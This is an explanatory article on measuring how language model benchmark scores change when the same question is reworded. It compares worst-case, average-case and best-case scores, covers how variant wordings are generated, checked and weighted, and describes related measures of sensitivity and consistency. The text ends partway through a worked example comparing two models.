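# Average-case and best-case robustness evaluation of language models

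## Three scores for the same question asked in different ways

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The user's starting text is called the prompt. Researchers measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the average mark, so a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly scores 70%.

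Benchmarks tend to ask each question in only one way. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *State of What Art?* that BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, pairs each task with a single instruction. A model may answer "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" but "Sydney" to "Australia has which city as its capital?", and a benchmark that contains only the first question would give it full marks.

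Robustness evaluation looks for differences in how well a model answers the same question asked in different ways. The evaluator prepares several variants of each question, such as a paraphrase, a new layout or a version with a typo, that should leave the correct answer unchanged, and marks the model on all of them. For each question, the lowest mark is the worst-case score, the average is the average-case score, and the highest is the best-case score.

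### The worst case came first

The interest in the lowest score comes from image classification, where a program assigns a label to a picture. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, trace it to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. An input altered on purpose to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. The worst case is the natural thing to measure here because an attacker chooses the alteration. If one harmful alteration exists within the allowed range, it matters little how rarely a random change would produce it.

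Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) then applied the idea to text, but they had to adapt it. An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts in whatever direction raises the classifier's error fastest, but words can't be adjusted this way because no word lies halfway between "big" and "large". Readers can also see that a word has changed. NLP researchers therefore required edits to preserve the text's meaning, rather than be too small to notice, and assumed that the right answer would stay the same. Wang and colleagues report that this assumption fails for a significant share of edited texts.

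Vision researchers also measured robustness without an attacker. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) defines one score as the size of the smallest geometric transformation, such as a rotation, that makes a classifier err. A second score measures how large random transformations must be before the probability of an error reaches a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.5. "Average case" and "worst case" were a familiar pair in machine learning by the time Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) wrote *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, which argues that training against the worst case can be overly conservative.

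Tests on text also shifted towards the accidental changes that occur in ordinary use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), Moradi and Samwald added realistic noise to characters and words and found that small changes could lower the performance of BERT and other models of that generation. Liang and colleagues included a test of this kind in HELM, an early general benchmark for large language models, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).

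HELM applies a fixed list of mild edits, including changed capitalisation and common misspellings, to each test item. When answers are marked right or wrong, an item counts as correct only if the model gets every version right. The unedited item is always one of the versions, so a model's robustness can never exceed its ordinary accuracy. This score is a worst case over a short list of edits, and an attacker could do much more damage. Searching for the most harmful edit takes many queries, each adapted to the answers so far, and HELM leaves out such a search as infeasible for an evaluation of its size. HELM also limits these tests to text classification, question answering and information retrieval, because it is hard to state in general how an edit to the prompt should change the reference answer when that answer is long free text.

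HELM also tests models on edits that change the right answer, to catch models that ignore the part of the question that matters. These edits don't count as variants here, but the same formula applies to them.

### What each score needs

Suppose for now that a model always gives the same answer to exactly the same prompt. (Real models often do not.) Let a benchmark have $n$ questions, let $V_i$ be the set of variants of question $i$, and let $s_i(v)$ be the model's mark on variant $v$, somewhere between 0 and 1. For each question there are three numbers:

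$$w_i=\min_{v\in V_i}s_i(v),\qquad a_i=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim D_i}\,[s_i(v)],\qquad b_i=\max_{v\in V_i}s_i(v).$$

Averaging each of these scores over the $n$ questions gives the benchmark's worst-case, average-case and best-case scores. In the average-case formula, $D_i$ is the variant distribution, which gives the probability of each variant, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of the marks weighted by those probabilities. The average-case score lies between the other two ($w_i\le a_i\le b_i$) as long as every variant drawn from $D_i$ belongs to $V_i$.

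Suppose a model scores 0, 1 and 0 on three wordings of a question. If the wordings are equally likely, the average is one third. If nine users in ten choose the second wording, the average is 0.9. The worst-case score is 0 and the best-case score is 1 either way, because they depend only on which wordings are in the set. Adding a wording that no user would ever type can lower a worst-case score from 1 to 0 without changing an average that gives it no weight. Adding wordings can never raise the worst-case score or lower the best-case score. A reader therefore learns little from a worst-case score of 40% without knowing the set of wordings, or from an average without knowing their distribution.

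Authors often choose the distribution without saying so. Mizrahi and colleagues define their average as the plain mean over all the instructions they collected. This is also a choice of distribution, because it treats each instruction as equally likely, so ten near-copies of one phrasing would count ten times.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, place the average and the worst case on one scale. They take the error on each variant, rather than the mark, raise it to the power $q$, average over the variant distribution and take the $q$-th root. At $q=1$ this is the ordinary average error. As $q$ grows, the largest errors count for more, and at $q=\infty$ only the largest counts. For a question that a model gets wrong in one of three equally likely wordings, the formula gives $(1/3)^{1/q}$, which is 0.33 at $q=1$, 0.58 at $q=2$, 0.90 at $q=10$,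 and 1 in the limit. The scale runs only from the average to the worst case, so it does not include the best case.

### Four questions, three wordings

The scores so far use per-question scoring, which takes the minimum or maximum for each question across its versions and then averages over questions. HELM does this, and *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) defines worst-case error the same way, as the expectation over examples of the largest error over each example's transformations.

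One can also do the two steps in the opposite order. Mizrahi and colleagues work with instruction templates, which are strings with a gap for the test item, such as "Write a word that omits the letter ___". They score each template over the whole dataset and only then take the maximum or the mean of the templates' scores. This is per-template scoring, and it can give a very different picture of the same marks. Suppose that a model answers four questions, each in three templates A, B and C, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

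| | A | B | C | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All four** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** |

The rows of the table make the model look fragile. Its worst-case score is 25%, its best-case score is 75%, and the wording decides whether it answers two of the four questions correctly. But every template scores exactly 50%, so wording seems to make no difference when we compare the columns. Under template B, the model loses a mark on question 2 and gains one on question 3, and the two changes cancel.

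*Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) measures robustness by the standard deviation of a model's dataset scores across instructions, with a smaller value meaning a more robust model. The model in the table would get a standard deviation of zero, a perfect result. In real data, changes in individual answers will rarely cancel out completely, but any partial cancelling makes a model look steadier than its answers are.

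The distortion always runs in the same direction. For any template $t$, the best mark on question $i$ is at least the mark under $t$, and averaging over the questions preserves the inequality:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v}s_i(v)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(t).$$

This holds for every template, including the best one, so the per-question best is never below the score of the best single template. By the same reasoning, with a minimum in place of the maximum, the per-question worst is never above the score of the worst single template. The average is the same whether we average over templates or questions first, provided that each template has the same weight for every question, because the order of summation doesn't matter.

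Which order to use depends on who picks the wording. A developer who builds a product around a fixed template can try several and keep the best one. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the per-template maximum for this use, with a fresh set of samples to check that the best template's score was not due to luck. A developer with a fixed template could not get the 75% in the table, because that requires using template A or C for question 2 and template B for question 3, and knowing in advance which question needs which.

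Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, object that earlier studies varied only the general instruction and averaged over the test cases. They argue that the best instruction may differ from case to case, and that users' real requests often do not separate an instruction from an input. Their benchmark takes whole requests and adds ten paraphrases of each, which GPT-4 drafted and people then checked and revised. They compute the worst, best and average performance over the eleven versions of each request, then average each score across requests. Per-question scoring is the only option here because the third paraphrase of one request has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another, so there is no shared prompt to score across requests.

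Their marks are also fractions between 0 and 1 rather than simply right or wrong. A judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the mark is the estimated probability that the tested model's answer wins. The three definitions apply to these marks unchanged.

### Right answers and steady answers

All three scores measure correctness, so computing them requires the right answer or at least a judge of quality. Consistency is a separate property, which is whether a model's answers to the variants of one question agree with each other, correct or not. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key.

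Question 4 in the table shows that a model's marks don't reveal whether its answers are consistent. The model gets the question wrong three times. It may have given the same wrong answer each time or three different ones, and the marks would be 0, 0, 0 either way. When marks are only 0 or 1, the gap between the best-case and worst-case scores is the share of questions that the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others, which is 50% in the example. A model that never changes its answer has a gap of zero, but a model with a gap of zero may still give different wrong answers to the same question.

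A model can also be consistent without being accurate. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a model that always gives the same output scores 100% on a robustness measure that checks only whether the output stays the same when the input changes. A language model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question would also score 100% on this measure. If B is the right answer to a quarter of the questions, its worst-case, average-case and best-case accuracy are all 25%.

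"Robustness" often means both consistency and accuracy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the ability to perform consistently and to give accurate and relevant responses when inputs vary. HELM's rule combines the two in a single score by counting an item as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model is inconsistent or wrong on every version. The average-case and best-case scores help to distinguish these possibilities. For example, if a model's worst-case score is 25% and its best-case score is 26%, it gets most items wrong on every version, and choosing better phrasings from that set of variants will hardly help.

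### An unsettled name

"Worst case" and "average case" have fairly stable meanings in this literature, but "best-case robustness" does not yet. In *MultiQ&A*, Cho and Watson (2025) use it for the per-question maximum, modelling their measure on HELM's. Cao and colleagues compute the same kind of quantity and call it "best performance". Mizrahi and colleagues use the similar term "maximum performance" for the score of the best single template. The model in the table would get 50% under their definition and 75% under the other two.

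The hesitation over the name is understandable, because "robust" usually describes something that holds up in bad conditions, while the best-case score is the maximum over wordings and so reflects the most favorable conditions in the set. A model that answers each question correctly in one of eleven wordings and incorrectly in the other ten has a best-case score of 100%.

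## Choosing the variants and their weights

Computing any of the three scores requires a set of variants. To make one, an evaluator decides which parts of a prompt may change, writes the variants, and discards any whose right answer differs from that of the original prompt. The average-case score also requires a weight for each remaining variant.

### What may change

The prompt below asks a model to classify a film review and gives it two solved examples.

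> Say whether the review is positive or negative. "I laughed all the way through" is positive. "I want my money back" is negative. Review: "The movie was good."

The right answer is "positive", and it remains "positive" after each change in this table.

| What changes | New version of that part |
|---|---|
| Characters | Review: "The moive was good." |
| Words | Review: "The film was good." |
| Whole sentence | Review: "I thought it was a good movie." |
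| Layout | REVIEW >> "The movie was good." |
| Order of examples | "I want my money back" is negative. "I laughed all the way through" is positive. |
| Instruction | Is this review positive or negative? |

Software can make many of these changes automatically. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit with 20 general transformations of characters, words and sentences, and 60 more for particular tasks. Layout and the order of examples became a concern once people began prompting models. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) lists both among the changes that alter a model's predictions.

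Changing the instruction differs from changing the review because different people control them. A developer writes one instruction for all the reviews, and can first test several and read them to check that they describe the same task. Strangers write the reviews, so nobody can choose their wording in advance. A bad instruction can also lower the marks on all the reviews, while a typo in one review affects only that review. An average over instructions therefore estimates how well a model does for a developer who hasn't tuned the prompt, while an average over wordings of the reviews estimates how well one finished product handles the different ways its users write.

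The distinction doesn't apply to someone who types a single request into a chatbot. Cao and colleagues note that such a person has at most a few requests and no known answers, so they can't compare instructions by testing them. Their benchmark of whole requests, RobustAlpacaEval, is meant for such users.

### The case against swapping words

Many robustness tests for text change only individual words. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that this covers too little of how people use language. The tests they criticise replace a word with a nearby one in a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers and places words from similar contexts close together. A model passes if its answer stays the same. Passing might mean that the model handles "the film was nice" as well as "the movie was good", but one-for-one swaps can't produce "an enjoyable thriller". The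 test may also require the same answer for opposite reviews, because "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and can lie close together.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose "semantic robustness" instead. The evaluator picks a linguistic rule, such as negation, and applies it to a text $s$ to get a set of new texts $S'$. An ideal judge, which they call an oracle, rejects any text that no longer belongs to the task (a risotto recipe is not a film review). Let $p$ be the model's performance on the original task and $p'$ its performance on the new texts. The model is robust to the rule if

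$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim S'}[p']\;\ge\;p-\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the loss that the evaluator will tolerate. With $p=0.90$ and $\tau=0.05$, the model has to average at least 0.85 on the new texts. So this is an average-case score with a pass mark. One difference is that a rule may change the right answer, as some of HELM's edits do. Negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and the model should now answer "negative".

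La Malfa and Kwiatkowska filled templates such as "It is false that this thriller movie is very good" with words from short lists. Small neural networks that scored about 90% on ordinary film reviews scored between 40% and 48% on the negated ones, which is worse than guessing between two labels. BERT, a much larger pretrained model, reached 79%. Networks trained to withstand small shifts in the embeddings generally did no better than the others on negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm.

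These results are evidence that a model can pass a word-swap test and still fail at negation. They are weaker evidence of how much such failures would harm users, since the average depends on a few templates that may be rare in real reviews. The models tested are also far smaller than today's.

### Writing the variants

Rules work well for typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates typing errors using each language's keyboard layout. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) takes misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and inserts them into test sentences at random. *NoiseQA* (2021) classes even real misspellings as synthetic noise if they are moved out of the sentences where people made them. For its natural test set, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed,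 so they couldn't correct their mistakes.

With a rule, the evaluator knows exactly what has changed and can repeat the change on any dataset, but a rule that rephrases whole sentences is much harder to write. Language models can rephrase sentences easily and at scale. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses automatic paraphrasing because rephrasing 53,966 questions by hand would be infeasible.

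The evaluator still has to control what the language model does. *Say It Another Way* (2025) requests one type of change at a time and forbids others. For example, when it asks the model to vary the prepositions, it also tells the model not to replace any other words with synonyms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has GPT-4o imitate realistic users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) asks for slang and tells the model not to repeat phrases like "hey, so like". The result is a language model's impression of a casual user, which may not be accurate.

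Another problem is that a model may have an advantage on paraphrases it wrote, since they are in its own style. In *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the paraphrases and then did well on them. The paper reports these results separately from its main comparison for this reason.

### Checking that the right answer is the same

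An evaluator can keep changes to an image small and assume that the right answer stays the same, since a panda under faint noise still looks like a panda. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that this doesn't work for text, where adding "not" can reverse a review's verdict. A review may also keep its verdict even if an evaluator rewrites every word. Edits can also produce sentences that nobody would write.

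Xu and colleagues therefore require an altered text to be fluent and keep its label, as well as resemble the original. They argue that only people can judge whether the label is the same. Fluency was also hard to check automatically. They tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, but it rated word salad as very acceptable.

Even people can't always tell from the sentences alone whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same only if the club is not, say, a sports club. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which tests robots, instructs a judge model to reject any paraphrase that resolves an ambiguity in the original. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented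 Commercial Recommendation* (2026) separates cosmetic rewordings from those that add a constraint such as a region. Someone who asks for the best accounting software in Germany may need a different answer from someone who doesn't name a country.

Many evaluators use a second model to check that a variant keeps the original's meaning. The model computes an embedding for each whole text, and the evaluator accepts the variant if its similarity to the original is above a threshold. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between rewordings of an instruction, well above a common threshold of 0.80. People who rated whether the same pairs asked for the same task gave them an average of 76 out of 100. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the human ratings are weaker evidence that the rewordings preserved the task.

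Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example of an error by the similarity model, which checks whether an edit preserves meaning. The model under test classifies whether one sentence implies another. It correctly predicts that "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down". After an edit changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", it correctly predicts that the sentences contradict each other. But the similarity model rates the edited sentence as close to the original, so an automatic test would count the new answer as an error. Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example because the mistake is made by the model that checks validity. In a first-order adversarial example, that model is right that the meaning is the same, and the model under test makes the mistake.

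To see how common such failures are, Morris attacked the similarity models directly, replacing at least three words in a sentence with their antonyms and looking for results that the similarity model still accepted. First-order examples turned up more than twice as often as second-order ones. This is only mildly reassuring, since antonyms are just one way to change a sentence's meaning. Morris also cites human ratings of earlier attacks, in which raters judged that only about 65% of the altered texts preserved the meaning. As a similarity model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which compares embeddings of whole sentences, separated good variants from bad ones better than BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, in all nine combinations of tested model and dataset.

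Modern language models probably write better paraphrases than those attacks did. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), two people judged 200 machine paraphrases, and one accepted 95% and the other 91%. Both rejected 3, and at least one rejected 25, so the share of invalid paraphrases is 1.5% or 12.5%, depending on whether one rejection is enough. A strict evaluator can discard the doubtful cases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) kept 262 of 285 rewrites after checking them for meaning, constraints, natural English and real change of wording.

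A few invalid variants lower the worst-case score much more than the average. Suppose each question has ten paraphrases, 5% of all paraphrases have a correct answer that differs from the answer key, and these faults are independent. A perfect model is marked wrong on every faulty paraphrase, so its average-case score is 95%. But the chance that a question has at least one faulty paraphrase is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, so the model's worst-case score is about 60%. Searching for harmful wordings would make this problem worse, because the search selects texts the model seems to fail on, including those whose meaning has changed.

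### How synthetic wordings compare with people's

An average-case score describes real use only if the variants also resemble what people type. *StudentEval* (2023) is one of the few collections with many human prompts for the same request. Eighty students who had taken one programming course wrote 1,749 prompts for 48 programming problems, an average of 36 per problem.

However, many of these prompts are not variants of each other. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined the same collection and found that the students' prompts failed because they lacked information, and that phrasing mattered much less. In web search, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021) compared pairs of queries that crowd workers had written for the same need, and classed 43% of the variations as changes in meaning. A strict validity check would therefore remove much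 of the variation among real users. The average over the remaining variants is a fair measure of sensitivity to wording, but it will probably overstate how often users get what they need.

The most detailed comparison of human and synthetic wordings also comes from web search. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,835 queries from 263 crowd workers with queries from eight language models. The workers had read short descriptions of 100 information needs, and the models wrote queries for the same needs. One description concerns a friend who worries about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which uses terms that someone who needed to search would probably not know.

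With a plain prompt, about a third of the models' queries contained at least one concept that no worker had used and that was prominent in the relevant documents. Telling the models to avoid such terms reduced this to about a fifth. The automatic count is too high, since human annotators agreed in only 45.5% of sampled cases that the concept required research. The models' queries also retrieved different documents. Assessors had already rated 91% of the top ten results for the workers' queries, compared with 59% for the models' queries from the plain prompt. The concepts that no worker had used explain very little of this difference, which Ma and colleagues attribute to broader differences in vocabulary and to incomplete ratings.

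Other comparisons found similar differences between human and synthetic queries. In *STaRK* (2024), people's queries contained more unusual expressions, such as "this sneaky bone-killing culprit", than synthetic ones did. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) found that queries written entirely by a language model were too specific and too formal, and that showing the model some human queries first made its queries much closer to human style. The survey *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) was a little more favourable, reporting that language models could reproduce human queries "to a limited extent" and retrieve a similar pool of documents.

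Greater variety doesn't fix the mismatch, because a diverse set can still consist of sentences that no user would type. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, found ChatGPT's paraphrases more diverse than those of crowd workers, whereas *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites several studies in which language models used a less varied vocabulary than people. Requests to a chatbot are longer than search queries, so the mismatch may be larger or smaller for chatbots.

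### What the weights do

Suppose that a model answers 95% of questions correctly when the text is clean and 60% when it contains typos. If 10% of users make typos, the average-case score is

$$0.9\times 95\%+0.1\times 60\%=91.5\%.$$

If half of them do, it is 77.5%. The model and the variants are the same in both cases.

The weights can also determine which of two models looks better. A second model might score 92% on clean text and 80% on text with typos. If 10% of users make typos, it averages 90.8%, slightly behind the first model, but if half of them do, it averages 86% and is well ahead. The two models have the same average when about 13% of users make typos.

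Real data on such rates are scarce. *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of programmers' prompts, gives an estimate that about one prompt in eight (12.5%) contains a typo. With this weight, the two models above are almost exactly tied. The estimate is rough because it comes from a spell-checker's output and a hand check of 200 flagged errors, of which only 33% to 40% were genuine. People who type quickly on a phone may make more mistakes than programmers do, and a single misspelling may do less damage than the heavy noise in some test sets.

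Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the weights should always refer to a specified group of users. Two distributions are involved. One gives the probability $P(d)$ that these users make request $d$, and the other gives the probability $K_u(v\mid d)$ that they phrase it as $v$. If $s(v)$ is the mark on wording $v$, the average for group $u$ is

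$$A_u=\sum_d P(d)\sum_v K_u(v\mid d)\,s(v).$$

The inner sum is the average-case score for one question, with $K_u$ as the variant distribution. The outer sum weights questions by the frequencies of real requests, instead of equally as the benchmark usually does.

A large gap between wordings doesn't determine this average. Zhao cites tests by Sclar and colleagues in which the layout of the prompt changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points, but how often users would see the bad results depends on how often they use the bad layouts. Zhao suggests estimating these frequencies from users' past edits, naturally occurring wordings and controlled studies. If the frequencies remain uncertain, the evaluator can compute the score for every plausible distribution and report the lowest. For example, if we know only that between 10% and 50% of the first model's users make typos,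 the evaluator would report 77.5%.

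## Measuring average-case robustness

An evaluator can estimate an average-case score in four steps: draw several variants of each question from the variant distribution, run the model on them, mark the answers and average the marks. If $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the variants drawn for question $i$, the estimate for that question is

$$\hat a_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_i(v_j),$$

and the mean of these estimates over all the questions is the estimate for the benchmark.

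A plain mean is correct here because variants are sampled in proportion to their weights. An evaluator with a fixed list of variants has to compute a weighted mean instead.

### Counting the noisy copies that keep their class

Researchers in image classification use the same procedure with random noise in place of rewording. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define the average-case robustness of a classifier at an image $x$ as the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ keeps its class:

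$$p^{\text{robust}}(x)=P_{\epsilon}\left[\arg\max_k f_k(x+\epsilon)=t\right].$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, $t$ is the class with the highest score on $x$ itself, and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The experiments use Gaussian noise, so each pixel value changes by a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Since $t$ is the classifier's own prediction rather than the right answer, this probability measures consistency. If the original prediction is correct, the probability equals the average-case score for that image.

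Han and colleagues point out that adversarial robustness depends only on whether this probability is below one. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 99% of the noisy copies of one image and 1% of those of another. Both images have an adversarial example, so a worst-case test rates them the same, even though the classifier gets almost every noisy copy of the second wrong. Han and colleagues consider the worst case more useful for security and the average case more useful for debugging a model or examining a dataset. Their point about adversarial robustness applies to noise within a fixed range, because unbounded Gaussian noise will occasionally turn any image into something else, so the probability is hardly ever exactly one.

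With a finite set of paraphrases, the average-case score for a question is below 1 whenever the model loses marks on any paraphrase with positive weight. A sample may miss these paraphrases. If the model fails on 1% of draws, ten draws will include no failures about 90% of the time.

### Faster estimates for images

The fraction of random noisy copies that keep their class is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from random draws. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of copies. Han and colleagues found that for small image networks the estimate took about 10,000 copies per image to settle, so they looked for a formula that needs few copies or none.

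The formula is simplest for two classes with a straight boundary between them. Let $g(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class's score over the other class's score. Dividing this lead by the length of its gradient (how fast the lead changes as the image changes) gives the distance from the image to the boundary. The probability of keeping the class is then

$$p^{\text{robust}}(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}\right),$$

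where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An image two standard deviations of noise away from the boundary keeps its class 97.7% of the time, and an image half a standard deviation away does so 69.1% of the time.

With more classes, noise can push an image across several boundaries at once. Adding the probabilities of crossing each one would count some noisy copies more than once. Han and colleagues avoid this with a multivariate normal distribution, which accounts for the angles between the boundaries.

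Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is only approximate for them. The paper's Taylor estimator replaces each boundary with a straight one based on the scores and gradients at the original image. Its second estimator, MMSE (minimum mean squared error), averages the scores and gradients over about five noisy copies, which fits the straight boundary to the whole neighbourhood of the image.

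Han and colleagues compared the Taylor and MMSE estimators with Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000 noisy copies. The MMSE estimator came closest, and the Taylor estimator was nearly as accurate. Both were more accurate when the noise was small, because a curved boundary is closer to straight over a short distance. They also stayed accurate over a wider range of noise on models trained to be more robust, because such models behave more like linear ones near each image.

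The speed-up depends on the hardware. For 50 images on an ordinary processor, Monte Carlo took 1 hour and 41 minutes, the Taylor estimator 8 seconds and the MMSE estimator 41 seconds. On a graphics processor that handled many copies at once, they took 35 seconds, less than 1 second and 2 seconds, respectively. The paper's stated speed-ups of 35 and 17 times match the graphics processor results.

A classifier's confidence in its prediction on the clean image takes even less compute to obtain, but on ordinary models it was not strongly correlated with average-case robustness, so it is not a reliable substitute. Robustness also varied a lot between classes, and one model kept the label "frog" under noise much more reliably than "airplane".

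### Why Gaussian noise does not suit text

These shortcuts rely on inputs that can change gradually, as pixel values can. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SALMAN* that text has no smooth neighbourhoods, because replacing a token with a synonym can disproportionately change the model's representation of the input.

One could still add Gaussian noise to the tokens' embeddings, but the resulting embeddings usually wouldn't match any token, so the average would be mostly over inputs that nobody can type. The gradient formulas also require the model's weights, which the providers of many commercial models don't publish.

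Cheng and colleagues avoid the jumps by condensing each text into one vector. They compare the distance between two texts in the model's first layer with the distance in its last, and count a text as fragile if the model greatly stretches or shrinks its distances to its neighbours. This gives a quick ranking of texts by fragility. But the neighbours are other texts from the dataset, which may have different correct answers, so the ranking doesn't estimate an average-case score.

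The definition and the Monte Carlo method carry over to text. The evaluator samples paraphrases or layouts instead of noise, and counts how often the model keeps its answer or answers correctly.

### What to report beside the mean

Besides the mean, evaluators most often report the standard deviation, which measures how far the marks typically lie from their average. They can compute it over the variants of each question or over the dataset scores of several templates. The second method can miss changes that cancel out across questions, as the example with four questions showed.

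The performance drop is usually the score on the original wording minus the average score on the variants, so it depends heavily on the original wording. For example, if two models both average 80% over the variants, but one scores 85% on the original and the other 75%, their drops are 5 points and −5 points.

Some authors define the drop differently. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) group perturbations by type and define the drop as the clean score minus the lowest score in the group. They also report the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest. When they paraphrased multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.1 70B, the mean drop over six benchmarks was −0.01 points, but the mean range was 2.37 points. The drop alone would suggest that paraphrasing had no effect.

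Strict agreement is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in every wording. It tends to fall as the number of wordings grows. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each wording with probability 98%, independently of the others. With ten wordings per question, it will give that answer to all of them about 82% of the time, and with fifty, about 36% of the time. Strict agreement is therefore comparable between two studies only if they used the same number of wordings per question.

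Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for classification that don't have this problem. They start by averaging the model's predictions for an input $x$ over $Q$ rephrasings $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_Q$ of the instruction:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}p(y\mid x,\rho_j).$$

If the model gives one definite answer each time, $p(y\mid x)$ is the share of rephrasings for which it predicts class $y$. The sensitivity for $x$ is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

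$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y=1}^{C}p(y\mid x)\,\ln p(y\mid x),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With six classes and 30 rephrasings, sensitivity is 0 if all 30 predictions agree, 0.18 if they split 27 to 3 between two classes, and 0.39 if they split 15 to 15. It reaches 1 when the predictions spread evenly over all six classes. Like strict agreement, it requires no right answers.

The second measure, which Errica and colleagues call consistency, does require them, and differs from consistency as defined earlier. It compares two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same class:

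$$1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\left|\,p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')\,\right|.$$

Suppose two questions both ask for a person's name. Across 30 rephrasings, a model labels the first question "person" 27 times and "place" 3 times, and labels the second "person" 15 times and "place" 15 times. The value for this pair is $1-\frac{1}{2}(0.4+0.4)=0.6$. Errica and colleagues use the measure to diagnose errors. If sensitivity and this value are both high, the rephrasings cause similar mistakes across the class, and a better prompt may help. If the value is low, the model itself may be the cause.

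Errica and colleagues tested four models on five datasets, using 30 rephrasings after finding that more made little difference. Llama 3 70B was less sensitive to rephrasing on a set of scientific texts from Web of Science than on TREC, which involves sorting questions by type, even though it made more mistakes on Web of Science. Its sensitivity was 0.043 on Web of Science and 0.127 on TREC. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.627 on Web of Science and 0.848 on TREC. Errica and colleagues also warn that standard deviations of these measures can mislead, because the values are far from normally distributed.

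Prompts that perform better on average may also be more stable when their style changes. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports this pattern across 132,000 prompt variations. Arithmetic alone would produce some correlation of this kind. When scores are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is 0.5 at an average of 50% but 0.22 at an average of 95%, because nearly all the scores are the same.

Errica and colleagues found that adding one solved example per class to Llama 3's prompts lowered sensitivity on two tasks but raised F1 on only one of them. When the task was to decide whether one text implies another, sensitivity fell from 0.157 to 0.048 and F1 rose from 0.569 to 0.818. On Web of Science, sensitivity fell from 0.043 to 0.030, but F1 also fell, from 0.627 to 0.580.

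### Two models that score 80%

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each in five templates. Model A fails the same 20 questions in every template and gives the same wrong answer each time. Model B fails each question in exactly one template, with 20 failures per template.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case score | 80% | 80% |
| Score of each template | 80% | 80% |
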